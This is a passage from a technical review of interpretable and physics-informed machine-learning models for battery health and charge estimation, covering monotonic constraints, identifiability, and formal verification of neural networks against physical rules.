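Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that reproduced the model exactly would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, the user does not know which 10 percent it gets wrong. When something goes wrong, engineers also have two models to troubleshoot. The first argument applies well to methods that imitate a model, such as LIME's local formula. It applies less well to exact SHAP values, which correctly divide up an output but are easy to misread.

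Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate than black boxes, though many developers accept black boxes because they believe it. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 percent. But reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, which describes a table of resistances and charging times better than a raw voltage recording.

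Other comparisons suggest that interpretable models do lose accuracy, but often only a little. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks, in which switching from opaque ensembles to an interpretable model caused only a limited loss of accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, as SOH estimation requires, the best were explainable boosting machines, which add up learned curves for the inputs, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. As *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out, developers face a trade-off only if none of the sufficiently accurate models is interpretable. They have to check this for each task.

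### Cycle life from two discharge curves

Severson, Attia, Jin and colleagues (2019) provided a well-known early example in battery research in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*. They fast-charged 124 LFP cells until they wore out, after 150 to 2,300 cycles, and tried to predict each cell's life from its first 100 cycles. Capacity alone was of little use because the median cell held 0.2 percent more charge after 100 cycles than at the start.

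The shape of the discharge curve was much more informative. For each cell, the researchers subtracted the charge delivered down to each voltage in cycle 10 from the charge delivered down to the same voltage in cycle 100, then calculated the variance of these differences. If the curve has kept its shape, the variance is close to zero and the cell will probably last long. Plotted on logarithmic scales, variance and cycle life lie close to a straight line, so anyone with the two curves can calculate the variance and roughly predict cycle life from it.

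The best models in the study used additional features and had a test error of 9.1 percent, or 91 cycles for a cell that lasts 1,000. Another model sorted cells into short-lived and long-lived groups after five cycles, with an error of 4.9 percent.

The variance is easy to calculate, but it does not identify which part of the cell has changed. It also requires two complete discharges under the same conditions, which rarely happen in a car. Geslin found that features can work by distinguishing charging protocols, and this may apply to the variance too, because the cells differed mainly in how the researchers charged them.

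Early prediction is harder when the conditions vary more. *Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* covers 236 cells from a Tesla Model 3, tested under 126 combinations of charging, discharging and voltage range. When its model predicted lifetime from the third diagnostic test, the average error was 118 equivalent full cycles, about 20 percent of the average life of 593 cycles. The model accounted for only 48 percent of the variation in lifetime between cells. Predicting at about 85 percent SOH instead reduced the average error to 76 cycles.

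A later study by some of the same researchers, TU Darmstadt's *Battery aging assessment* (2026), did better by using features tied to the state of each electrode. It reports average errors below 70 cycles from fewer than 30 equivalent full cycles of data, including under aging conditions new to the model.

### TIDE: two constrained parts and a free one

*TIDE*, which found that competing networks often violated expected aging behavior, builds its own SOH estimator as a sum of three parts. It uses 140 cells from the public fast-charging dataset that accompanies the 2019 study, and puts all the data from each cell in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

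The first part is an exponential decline with the cycle number $i$, minus a term for internal resistance $r$:

$$C_1 = a\,e^{-bi} - d\,r$$

Training data determine the constants $a$, $b$ and $d$. The second part corrects this estimate but can only fall as cycle number or resistance rises:

$$C_2 = \beta_0 - \sum_{p}\sum_{h} \alpha_{ph}\,\mathrm{softplus}(\beta_{ph}x_p + \gamma_{ph})$$

Here $x_p$ is one of the aging inputs, $h$ counts the terms that each input receives, and $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, which always rises with $z$. The software passes every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through softplus, so they cannot be negative. Each term in the sum therefore rises with $x_p$, and because of the minus sign, $C_2$ falls as $x_p$ rises, whatever values training produces.

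The third part, $C_3$, is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which places a learned curve on each connection between its nodes. It receives the remaining features, such as temperature and voltage statistics, and has no restriction on its direction. The complete estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SOH}} = C_1 + \mu + \sigma\,(C_2 + C_3)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ convert the two corrections back to the SOH scale.

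*TIDE* measures consistency by raising either cycle number or resistance by a quarter of a standard deviation, holding the other inputs fixed, and counting how often the estimate rises. The table compares versions of the model with the most accurate competing network.

| Model | RMSE, points of SOH | Violations for cycle number | Violations for resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ alone | 3.97 | 0% | 0% |
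| $C_1 + C_2$ | 3.56 | 0% | 0% |
| $C_1 + C_3$ | 1.36 | 0% | 3.01% |
| All three parts | 0.81 | 0% | 0% |
| Best competing network | 0.80 | 31.48% | 91.90% |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold network alone | 3.18 | 0.25% | 2.80% |

The full model is about as accurate as the best black box, which supports Rudin's argument. But the two parts with a physical rationale are off by about 3.6 points on their own, so most of the accuracy depends on the free part.

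#### What the free part can still break

The violation rate is zero by design. The complete model uses cycle number and resistance directly only in parts whose output falls as these inputs rise, so increasing either one alone cannot raise the estimate.

In a real cell, the inputs do not change one at a time. The free part of the model depends on a recent average of resistance and on the product of cycle number and resistance. Suppose a cell's resistance grows from 16 to 17 milliohms around cycle 500. The product rises from 8,000 to 8,500, and the average rises too. The consistency test would raise the resistance but leave the product at 8,000, which is impossible in a real cell. If the constrained parts lowered the estimate by 0.4 points and the free part raised it by 0.6, the estimate would rise by 0.2 points as the cell aged, even though the model had passed the test.

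Plots in *TIDE* show that the free part makes positive corrections in response to both derived features, but they do not show whether these corrections ever outweigh the other parts. *TIDE* acknowledges that its test does not follow how a real cell changes as it ages. A stricter test would update every feature calculated from resistance whenever resistance changes.

Even a perfectly consistent model can be wrong, because a rule about direction does not determine how much each cycle or milliohm should lower the estimate. The formula $100 - r - c$, one of the three that fitted the same laboratory data, falls with both resistance and cycle count, so it would pass the test with no violations. It would still be wrong for a battery whose resistance had barely grown.

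#### One formula for the whole model

*TIDE* then searches for a short formula that reproduces the trained model's estimates. It arrives at

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SOH}} = \sqrt{G + \sqrt{0.9006 - 0.0739\,(c + \bar v)}}$$

$$G = s\,(-0.00794\,x - 0.02017\,\bar r - 0.04988)$$

with cycle number $c$, mean voltage $\bar v$, voltage variability $s$, the product of cycles and resistance $x$, and average recent resistance $\bar r$. All five are on a standardized scale, where 0 is the average in the training data and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A cell that is average in every respect gets an SOH of 97.4 percent. If its cycle number is one standard deviation higher and nothing else changes, the estimate is 95.4 percent.

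Because $s$ multiplies the whole bracket, its sign reverses the effect of resistance. The table keeps the other inputs at their average.

| Voltage variability | Estimate at average resistance | Estimate at resistance one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| One standard deviation below average | 99.9% | 100.9% |

In cells with less voltage variability than average, higher resistance therefore raises the estimated health. Raising $x$ as well would strengthen the effect, since $x$ has the same sign as $\bar r$. Such combinations may be rare in the data, and *TIDE* restricts the formula to the range on which it was evaluated. However, *TIDE* reports no violation rate for the formula. A reader can quickly find this problem in the formula, whereas finding it in a network would take a well-chosen test.

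The formula's RMSE is 1.29 points, compared with 0.81 for the full model. This is still well within the several percent that often suffices for scheduling a replacement. However, the formula's estimates differ from the full model's by 1.41 points, more than they differ from the measured SOH. An engineer who installed the full model and used the formula to understand it would have the pair of disagreeing models that Rudin warns about. Installing the formula instead avoids this, but raises the RMSE by about half a point.

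### Models that output measurable quantities

Instead of making the whole calculation readable, developers can make a network pass its information through a few quantities that a laboratory could measure. *Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* does this with four numbers: the capacities of the negative and positive electrodes, $C_-$ and $C_+$, and the fraction of each that lithium fills at the start of a discharge, $x_0$ and $y_0$. After the cell has delivered a charge $Q$, its resting voltage should be

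$$V(Q) = U_+\!\left(y_0 + \frac{Q}{C_+}\right) - U_-\!\left(x_0 - \frac{Q}{C_-}\right)$$

$U_+$ and $U_-$ are the voltage curves of the two electrode materials, measured separately. As the cell discharges, the positive electrode fills and the negative electrode empties.

The four numbers also give the amount of usable lithium, $x_0C_- + y_0C_+$. Suppose a new cell has electrode capacities of 5.5 Ah (negative) and 5.6 Ah (positive), with filled fractions of 0.90 and 0.25. It contains 6.35 Ah of usable lithium. After aging, the capacities are 4.9 and 5.4 Ah and the fractions are 0.88 and 0.28, which gives 5.82 Ah. The cell has lost 11 percent of its negative electrode capacity, 4 percent of its positive electrode capacity and 8 percent of its usable lithium.

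These figures can matter more than SOH for charging. A cell that has lost much of its negative electrode has less graphite to absorb lithium, so lithium may plate at a current that another cell with the same SOH tolerates. A technician can also check the figures by opening the cell and measuring samples of each electrode.

One network estimates the four numbers from charging data, and a second, the decoder, turns them into a complete slow discharge curve. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the error in that curve, its mismatch with the equation, and penalties for values outside reasonable limits. Without the physical terms, the model could still predict the curve, but the four numbers would have no physical meaning.

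The researchers tested the model on cells whose charging and discharging protocols were absent from the training data. Its average SOH error was 1.35 points. After retraining on a second set of cells, it could predict the result of a slow discharge lasting nearly 80 hours from 20 minutes of a fast one.

The decoder's voltage curve had an average error of 10.1 mV, compared with 18.4 mV for the curve calculated from the four numbers. *Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* attributes the difference to changes in the electrodes' own voltage curves during aging, which the equation doesn't include. The SOH estimate comes from the decoder, so a flexible part of the model corrects for what the equation leaves out, as in TIDE. The study compares the four numbers with values fitted to diagnostic discharges, but that fit relies on the same kind of equation, so agreement between them is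 weaker evidence than measurements from opened cells would be.

*Interpretable Battery Aging without Extra Tests via Neural-Assisted Physics-based Modelling* uses a simpler physical description, an equivalent circuit, and fits two numbers to every discharge. $R_{\text{dyn}}$ measures how far the whole voltage curve sags under load, and $R_W$ measures the extra drop near the end of the discharge. The paper suggests discharging more gently at high power when $R_{\text{dyn}}$ is high, and setting stricter low-voltage limits when $R_W$ is high.

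The fit first chooses $R_{\text{dyn}}$ to match the whole curve with the $R_W$ term switched off, then chooses $R_W$ to account for what remains at low voltage. The method keeps the circuit's ordinary resistance, $R_0$, the same for all cycles. If $R_0$ grows as the cell ages, the fit will probably count that growth as part of $R_{\text{dyn}}$, and an engineer who takes the name $R_{\text{dyn}}$ literally will look for the wrong cause.

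### Adding battery equations to the training

A physics-informed neural network has the physics in the quantity that training minimizes, called the loss. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat y_i - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac{d\hat y}{dt}(t_j) - g(\hat y, t_j)\right)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error on $N$ measurements. The second term penalizes any mismatch between $g$, the rate of change given by a battery equation, and the network's rate, which the software calculates exactly from the network's weights. If the equation gives a loss of 0.02 points of SOH per cycle and the network's curve rises by 0.01 points per cycle at cycle 800, the mismatch is 0.03. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much such mismatches count.

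The $M$ points in the second term need no measurements, so developers can place them at ages that no tested cell has reached. This is the main reason to expect better extrapolation.

A model can be called "physics-informed" even when $g$ is not a known law. *PiDDM* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison a published model in which $g$ is itself a neural network that learns the aging rate from the data. The only battery knowledge imposed on that model is a penalty for rising SOH.

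#### Extrapolating to more worn cells

*Real-Time Physics-Aware Battery Health Monitoring from Partial Charging Profiles* (Gu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single particle model, which represents each electrode as one sphere and ignores the electrolyte. A well-established equation describes how lithium diffuses inside the electrodes. The researchers trained a network to solve this model for any amount of active material, the part of each electrode that can store lithium, between 70 and 100 percent of the original amount.

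To assess a cell, an optimizer tries 1,000 pairs of values for the active material in the two electrodes and picks the pair whose calculated voltage best fits the last part of the cell's charging curve. This takes 34 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for a conventional solver. A linear formula can then convert the two values into SOH.

The researchers tested this on four large commercial cells charged at a rate that would fill them in two hours. They fitted the linear formula to data above a certain SOH and tested it on data below that level. For comparison, they trained a convolutional network on the raw voltage.

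| Training range | Test range | Error, linear formula on active material | Error, network on raw voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 85% SOH | Below 85% | 1.09% | 3.35% |
| 100 to 90% SOH | Below 90% | 1.31% | 5.91% |

The final step, which computes SOH from two physical quantities, is interpretable in Rudin's sense. But the comparison changes both the inputs and the type of model. Neural networks often extrapolate poorly, so a linear formula on a simple voltage feature might also have beaten this network. The nearly straight line between active material and capacity is also unsurprising, because the amount of active material largely determines how much charge an electrode can hold.

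Another test by Gu and colleagues separates these effects better. They trained neural networks on six of seven cells and tested them on the seventh, using either the voltage or the two active-material values as input. The active-material values gave a lower error for every cell. For the hardest cell to estimate, the error was 2.9 percent with these values and 12.9 percent with voltage. Errors in practice may be higher, because the reported figures come from the best of five training runs and all the cells aged at 25 °C.

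Guo, Vilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging battery design and health assessment through virtual sensing and physics-informed learning*, attempted a much longer extrapolation. They included an equation for the cracking of electrode particles in the loss and trained the network on cells aged at 0 to 35 °C. For each new cell, the network received data from at most the first 2 percent of the cell's life, which was 19 equivalent full cycles for the longest-lived cell.

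The network then predicted the rest of the capacity loss with an average error of about 5 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for three ordinary networks. Its error in predicting end of life was 15 to 22 percent, six to eight times lower than the others' according to the researchers. This is strong evidence that an equation helps when data are scarce, but for a cell that lasts 950 cycles, the prediction would still be off by 140 to 210 cycles.

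### Penalties and built-in constraints

A penalty makes violations of a rule costly, but training will accept some violation if it improves the fit to the data. Suppose noisy measurements suggest that SOH rose by 1 point between two cycles, and a squared penalty discourages any rise $z$. Training then minimizes

$$(z - 1)^2 + \lambda z^2$$

which gives $z = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$, the estimate still rises by 0.1 points. No finite weight brings the rise to zero, and a very large one makes the network ignore the measurements.

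Some other forms of penalty can eliminate a violation at a particular point, but they still act only where the training software evaluates them. Chen and colleagues trained their comparison network with a penalty of weight 20 on any rise in SOH from one cycle to the next. When they left the last tenth of each cell's life out of training, the network's estimates spiked upward late in life under several test protocols.

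*Bridging the Physics–Data Gap with FNO-Guided Conditional Flow Matching* (Okita, 2025) combined several physical penalties with a learned correction. With these, 98.4 percent of battery predictions declined as they should, up from 67.3 percent. A safety assessor would still have to consider the other 1.6 percent.

A built-in constraint restricts what the model can produce, so it holds for every input without a separate proof. TIDE's second part is one example. Gu and colleagues use another for the lithium concentration $c$ in an electrode. In simplified form, during charging of the negative electrode it is

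$$c(t) = c_{\text{start}} + \bigl(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\bigr)\,(c_{\max} - c_{\text{start}})\,\hat c(t)$$

where $\hat c$ is the network's output, squeezed to between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a time constant. At $t = 0$ the bracket with the exponential is zero, so the concentration starts at exactly the right value. It can never exceed the maximum the material can hold, even if the network's weights are random.

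Chen and colleagues built the decline of capacity into their model in a similar way. Their network doesn't estimate capacity directly. It supplies parameters for an equation that gives the loss in each cycle:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = -k_1 e^{-E_1/RT}\,t^{\alpha} - k_2 e^{-E_2/RT}\,D^{b_1}A^{b_2}$$

The first term represents growth of the protective film on the graphite, and the second represents lithium lost through cycling. $T$ is the temperature, $R$ the gas constant, $D$ the depth of discharge and $A$ the total charge passed through the cell. The model starts from one measured capacity and subtracts the calculated loss cycle by cycle.

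The researchers compared this with an ordinary network and the penalized one on 55 cells under six protocols, keeping 12 for testing. The table gives the RMSE in points of SOH.

| Test | Ordinary network | Penalized network | Decline built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on whole lives | 1.45 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Training without the last tenth of life | 2.26 | 1.49 | 0.94 |
| The same, for one randomized-discharge protocol | 1.25 | 1.51 | 1.81 |

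The built-in version was best on average, but it did worse than the ordinary network on the protocol in the last row. It also had an overall advantage because it starts from a measured capacity for each test cell. All three models received charging measurements from the late cycles too, so the test shows how well they estimate a worn cell's health, not how well they forecast it.

The decline is certain only if the learned factors $k_1$ and $k_2$ stay positive. The researchers describe their prediction for the difficult protocol only as "more nearly monotonic". A developer who wants a guarantee could force the factors to be positive with softplus, as Guo and colleagues do for the parameters of their cracking equation.

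### Different parameters, same curve

A fitted parameter with a physical name is informative only if it is identifiable, meaning that just one value fits the measurements. In the single particle model, the voltage depends on the product of an electrode's area, thickness and active fraction. A cell that has lost 10 percent of its electrode area would have the same voltage curve as one that has lost 10 percent of its active fraction, so voltage data cannot show which loss occurred.

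The single particle model contains dozens of parameters, but Gu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that six independent ones are enough to describe it. They varied each of the six by up to 10 percent and found that the active fractions of the two electrodes affected the voltage most, so they fitted only those and fixed the other four.

Fixing parameters makes the fit stable, but aging can then be attributed to the wrong cause. If the reaction at the electrode surface slows down, the optimizer can only adjust the active fractions. Neither fitted value represents lithium lost to the protective film or to plating, so that loss may appear as missing electrode material. SOH could still be accurate while the diagnosis was wrong, and a technician would discover this only by opening the cell.

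Temperature causes a similar problem in the equation Chen and colleagues use. If every cell ages at 25 °C, the data determine only the combined value of $k e^{-E/RT}$. Multiplying $k$ by 100 and raising $E$ by 11.4 kJ per mole leaves the aging rate at 25 °C unchanged. At 0 °C the second set of parameters gives a rate about a third lower, and at 45 °C about a third higher. Both sets would have the same test error at 25 °C, so only tests at another temperature could show which is right.

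The network also produces new values of $E_1$ and $E_2$ for every cycle, although a reaction's activation energy is normally constant. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the learned values as independently measured electrochemical parameters.

Guo and colleagues use a random forest to estimate design parameters, such as the thickness of the negative electrode and the speed of lithium diffusion in it, from short stretches of charging data. They call this virtual sensing. Adding one such estimate reduced the error in predicted capacity loss by up to 39 percent, so the estimates contain useful information. But the forest was trained on simulated cells whose parameters varied with a standard deviation of only 1 percent. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it could not estimate a diffusion speed half the original. The improved predictions do not show that "thickness"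 in the model equals the actual thickness of the electrode.

### When the physics in the model is wrong or incomplete

Requiring capacity to fall with every cycle is an approximation, because cells sometimes gain capacity. In the fast-charging data that TIDE uses, the median cell gained 0.2 percent in its first 100 cycles, which hardly matters next to an error of 0.81 points. Some recoveries are larger, as in the Munich cells after their long rest.

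*Diagnostic-free onboard battery health assessment* found that diagnostic tests can themselves increase capacity. Its cycle-by-cycle tracking of estimated electrode states showed a rise in capacity after each full-range test. A model that forbids any rise would treat this gain as noise. Chen and colleagues saw this drawback under a protocol whose measurements contained small increases, where the penalized network had a slightly lower average error than their own model.

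A strict rule can also prevent a model from correcting its errors. A model that calculates capacity by subtracting losses can't raise its estimate after subtracting too much. A fleet operator who uses it to decide which batteries to retire could retire a healthy pack after one period of overestimated wear, unless someone resets the starting value.

An equation can improve predictions without being correct. The penalty with the highest priority in Okita's model, labeled "conservation", requires a combination of squared temperature and squared capacity to stay constant. Battery physics contains no such law, and a cell that lost capacity at a steady temperature would violate this constraint. Yet the penalty improved extrapolation by 12.3 percent, more than any of the other three. It may have helped only by limiting how freely the network could vary. A lower test error is therefore poor evidence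 that the equation is correct, but a battery engineer can read the equation and reject it.

Missing mechanisms are harder to notice. The aging equation used by Chen and colleagues has no separate terms for lithium plating, loss of active material or breakdown of the positive electrode. Training can absorb these effects into the learned coefficients only if they appear in the data. Gu and colleagues recommend their model for moderate charging rates because it ignores the electrolyte, and they list film growth and plating as possible extensions. None of these models describes an internal short circuit, so even a perfectly readable aging estimate would not warn of one.

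Guo and colleagues describe how leaving out a mechanism can distort a model's predictions. Fixed physical constraints pushed their predictions toward smooth curves and long battery lives, and could miss abrupt changes such as the rapid fade that began near cycle 150 in a cell at 0 °C. Lithium plating is most likely in the cold, and an equation for particle cracking does not include it. They address this by letting the equation's parameters change as new measurements arrive. This helps once the measurements contain signs of the fade, but a driver who charges quickly on the first cold day of winter needs the warning before then.

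## How can physical validity be checked and not assumed?

A model can still violate the physics built into it, because training can override a physics penalty and an unconstrained part of the model can outweigh a constrained one. Engineers therefore have to specify the model's required behavior precisely enough to test or prove that the model complies, then look for violations across the battery's full operating range.

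### Three specifications for an SOC estimator

Suppose an estimator $f$ takes a short record $x$ of voltage, current and temperature and returns SOC in percent. A range rule keeps the output possible:

$$0 \le f(x) \le 100 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ the sensors can report}$$

A voltage rule applies to a cell at rest. With no current and a fixed temperature $T$, a higher voltage must never give a lower SOC:

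$$V_1 \le V_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(V_1, T) \le f(V_2, T)$$

A rate rule limits how fast the estimate can change when a current of size $I$ amperes flows for $\Delta t$ seconds through a cell of capacity $Q$ ampere-hours:

$$\bigl|f(x_{t+\Delta t}) - f(x_t)\bigr| \le \frac{100\,I\,\Delta t}{3600\,Q} + \varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for sensor noise. A current of 60 A for 10 seconds can change the state of charge of a 60 Ah cell by at most 0.28 percentage points, plus the tolerance.

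A developer can satisfy the range rule by limiting the output to 0–100, but a faulty raw output of 130 then appears as an ordinary 100. The voltage rule fails for LFP cells unless the cells being compared have the same charge and discharge history. Because of hysteresis, a half-full cell that has just charged can show a higher voltage than a slightly fuller one that has just discharged.

In the rate rule, $Q$ has to be the present capacity. Once the 60 Ah cell has aged to 51 Ah, the same 10 seconds can change its SOC by 0.33 points, so a limit calculated for a new cell could reject a correct estimate. The rule also rejects the sudden jump an estimator needs to correct a wrong starting value after a restart, so engineers would have to exempt restarts.

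An estimator that always returned 50 percent would pass all three checks unless a stricter rate rule required the change in its estimate to match the counted charge within the tolerance.

### Proving a rule for every input

A test runs the model at chosen points. A proof has to cover all the points in between, and one way to do that is to push whole ranges of inputs through the model. A very small network shows how this works:

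$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2v - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le v \le 1$$

ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here $v$ could be a cell's voltage and $y$ its SOC, both scaled from 0 to 1.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. As $v$ runs from 0 to 1, $2v-1$ runs from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on $y$ is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1.

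The true range is 0 to 0.5. The interval bound is sound, because no output can fall outside it, but it is loose. It lets the two ReLUs take their extreme values independently, although both depend on the same $v$. The bound proves that the SOC never exceeds 100 percent but not that it never goes negative, so the result for the range rule is "unknown", not a violation.

Linear bounds keep track of $v$. When the input $z$ of a ReLU can be negative or positive, the output lies below a straight line joining its two end points and above any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For this network that gives

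$$\alpha(2v-1) - 0.5v \;\le\; y \;\le\; v - \beta(v - 0.5)$$

The software can set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ freely. With $\beta = 1$, the $v$ on the right cancels and the upper bound is exactly 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the lower bound is −0.25, which is better than −0.5 but still not enough.

Splitting the input at $v = 0.5$ finishes the proof. Below 0.5, both ReLUs return zero, so $y = 0$. Above 0.5, both are active and the network reduces to $y = v - 0.5$, which runs from 0 to 0.5. The same split proves the voltage rule, because the slope is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, so it is never negative.

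*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools that mostly use versions of these steps. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds, improves the slopes step by step, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. Until a new version in 2026, the competition's standard specification language could not express rules that require running the same network twice, as the voltage and rate rules do.

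Splitting takes much more computation as the number of ReLUs grows. Each ReLU is either on or off, so 32 of them have up to 4.3 billion on-off patterns, though good bounds rule out most of these early. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that checking whether a network's output always rises with an input is co-NP-complete, even when the inputs are only zeros and ones. Computer scientists expect the worst-case time for such problems to grow exponentially.

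Developers can avoid much of this computation by designing the network so that its output cannot fall when an input rises, which is guaranteed if no weight is negative and every activation function is increasing. The output is then lowest when every input is at its minimum and highest when every input is at its maximum, so checking the range rule takes two runs of the network. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses the same kind of shortcut to certify the safety of a simulated network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. The paper studies systems that change over time, not estimators, but it shows that proofs can scale to large problems with this structure.

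### Attribution against proof: a study of soil

The clearest comparison of attribution with proof comes from earthquake engineering, not from batteries. Kumar trained tree-based models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The models predict whether the ground spread sideways, using groundwater depth, ground slope, the strength of the shaking and the distance to a free face, such as a river bank. Kumar wrote four rules:

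- **Groundwater:** if the groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model must not predict spreading.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** more than 2.5 km from a free face and with shaking below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule must hold at least where the slope is under 0.1 percent.

To check a rule, Kumar translated every tree into nested if-then-else statements and gave a solver their sum and the rule's negation. The solver then searches for an input that breaks the rule. In a simplified example, a model predicts spreading when the sum of its two trees is above zero, and the rule is that it must not predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. At such sites, the first tree can return only −0.1 or 0.05, and the second only −0.3 or 0.2. The largest sum is 0.25, so the solver returns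 a site with that sum as a counterexample. If the first tree could return at most −0.2 at these sites, no sum could exceed zero and the rule would hold.

Kumar's main model had 100 trees, and the solver found a counterexample to each rule within a second. The table also includes explainable boosting machines with extra terms for pairs of inputs.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules proved |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | None |
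| XGBoost, direction fixed for three inputs | 69.3% | Shaking |
| Boosting machine, unconstrained | 80.1% | None |
| Boosting machine, direction fixed for shaking | 70.5% | Shaking |
| Boosting machine, direction fixed for all four inputs | 67.2% | Shaking, distance, flat ground |

None of the five met every rule. Kumar also compared 33 variants, but checked them only against the shaking rule on 120 sample profiles. No variant above 80 percent accuracy passed that check, so none of those met all four rules.

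The constraints reduced accuracy substantially. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right at 58 percent of the sites, so the fully constrained boosting machine kept less than half of the unconstrained one's advantage over that guess. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from patterns peculiar to Christchurch. The loss also depends on the problem and the design, since TIDE's monotone part barely reduced the accuracy of its SOH estimator.

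Constraining the direction of an input's effect does not ensure that the output's value is correct. The last model in the table lowered its risk estimate steadily as groundwater got deeper, but it still predicted spreading at 5.003 m, with a probability of 50.3 percent. A battery model could likewise obey the voltage rule and still report 40 percent charge for an empty cell.

#### What SHAP showed

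At one site, the unconstrained model broke the groundwater rule by putting the probability of spreading at 91 percent although the groundwater was 5.65 m deep. SHAP gave +1.67 to distance, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater, so the factor that made the prediction break the rule ranked last. An engineer reading these scores would see a plausible explanation based on strong shaking and sloping ground.

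The SHAP scores correctly showed that groundwater lowered the prediction, but the effect was far too small, and SHAP cannot show how large it should have been. SHAP was more useful for checking the shaking rule. A plot over many sites showed the scores falling between 0.42 and 0.52 g, where they should have risen, and earlier researchers had found this problem through SHAP. Attribution can therefore help an engineer find a violation, but an explanation that looks clean is not evidence that the model has no violations.

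Ordinary testing also did poorly. Kumar evaluated the unconstrained model at 1.6 billion evenly spaced points in 184 seconds and found no violation of the distance rule, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed the violations because they lay between 2.500 and 2.505 km, a strip narrower than its spacing.

A strip 5 m wide may not matter, though. The model gave a probability of 54 percent just beyond a threshold that Kumar chose, and a rule starting at 2.51 km might have passed. A solver does not distinguish trivial violations from dangerous ones, so engineers need to check how large each violation is and whether a real site or battery could have the inputs that produce it.

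The method would carry over directly to the random forests and XGBoost models that estimate SOH. But battery features are closely linked, so a solver can return physically impossible records as counterexamples unless engineers exclude them. Kumar points to methods that keep counterexamples close to the training data. These reduce false alarms but can also hide violations in unfamiliar conditions, where a battery model is most likely to fail.

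### Proofs for SOC estimators and similar sensors

In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) calculated output bounds for a convolutional network that estimates SOC from 30 time steps of voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current. For 100 consecutive records from a test at −10 °C, they let the inputs vary by a percentage of their mean and checked whether every possible output stayed within 5 percent of the actual SOC.

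| Inputs with noise | Size of noise | Records proved within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 to 10% | 100 of 100 |
| All five | 1% | 100 of 100 |
| All five | 2.5% | 0 of 100 |

The zero does not mean that the network failed, because the method is sound but gives loose bounds, and some of the outputs it allows for may never occur. The good result for one input is also only limited reassurance. Pal and colleagues disturbed the third input, which is temperature if they list the inputs in the same order as the data, and Skoglund and colleagues found in their stuck-bit experiment that temperature affected their own network least. A proof for voltage noise alone would have been more useful.

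Noise in the last time step alone gave the same percentages as noise in all 30, which suggests that the network relies mainly on the latest sample. The study did not prove the range rule, because the researchers replaced negative lower bounds with zero. For a second network, which predicts the remaining life of jet engines, they could prove that predictions stay close to the truth for only 13 of 100 records at the lowest noise level. That network was inaccurate even without noise, and such a proof is impossible for a record whose prediction is already wrong.

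Bosch has tried something similar on a virtual sensor, a model that estimates a quantity no physical sensor measures. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used a network with 32 hidden units to estimate the fuel injected into an engine. They allowed noise of 1 percent in one sensor and 0.1 percent in another, based on noise they had measured. The table gives the average error relative to the true quantity on 1,000 test cases.

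| Condition | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 6.6% | 10.8% |
| Random noise | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Worst noise that a search found | 43.9% | 16.4% |
| Proven limit | 45.6% | 16.5% |

Random noise barely affected the ordinary network, so it would have passed a conventional noise test. Noise of the same size in the worst possible pattern raised its error more than sixfold. Real sensors are unlikely to produce that exact pattern, but the proven limit holds for any pattern they produce.

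Robust training minimizes the worst error that the bounds allow instead of the error on clean data. This lowered the proven error limit by almost two-thirds but made the network less accurate without noise. Wong and colleagues then applied the robust objective only to large injection quantities, which matter most. In that range, the error without noise was about 3 percent and the proven limit was 10.69 percent, compared with 2.7 and 17.78 percent for ordinary training. An SOC developer could do the same for nearly full cells, where an underestimate can lead to overcharging.

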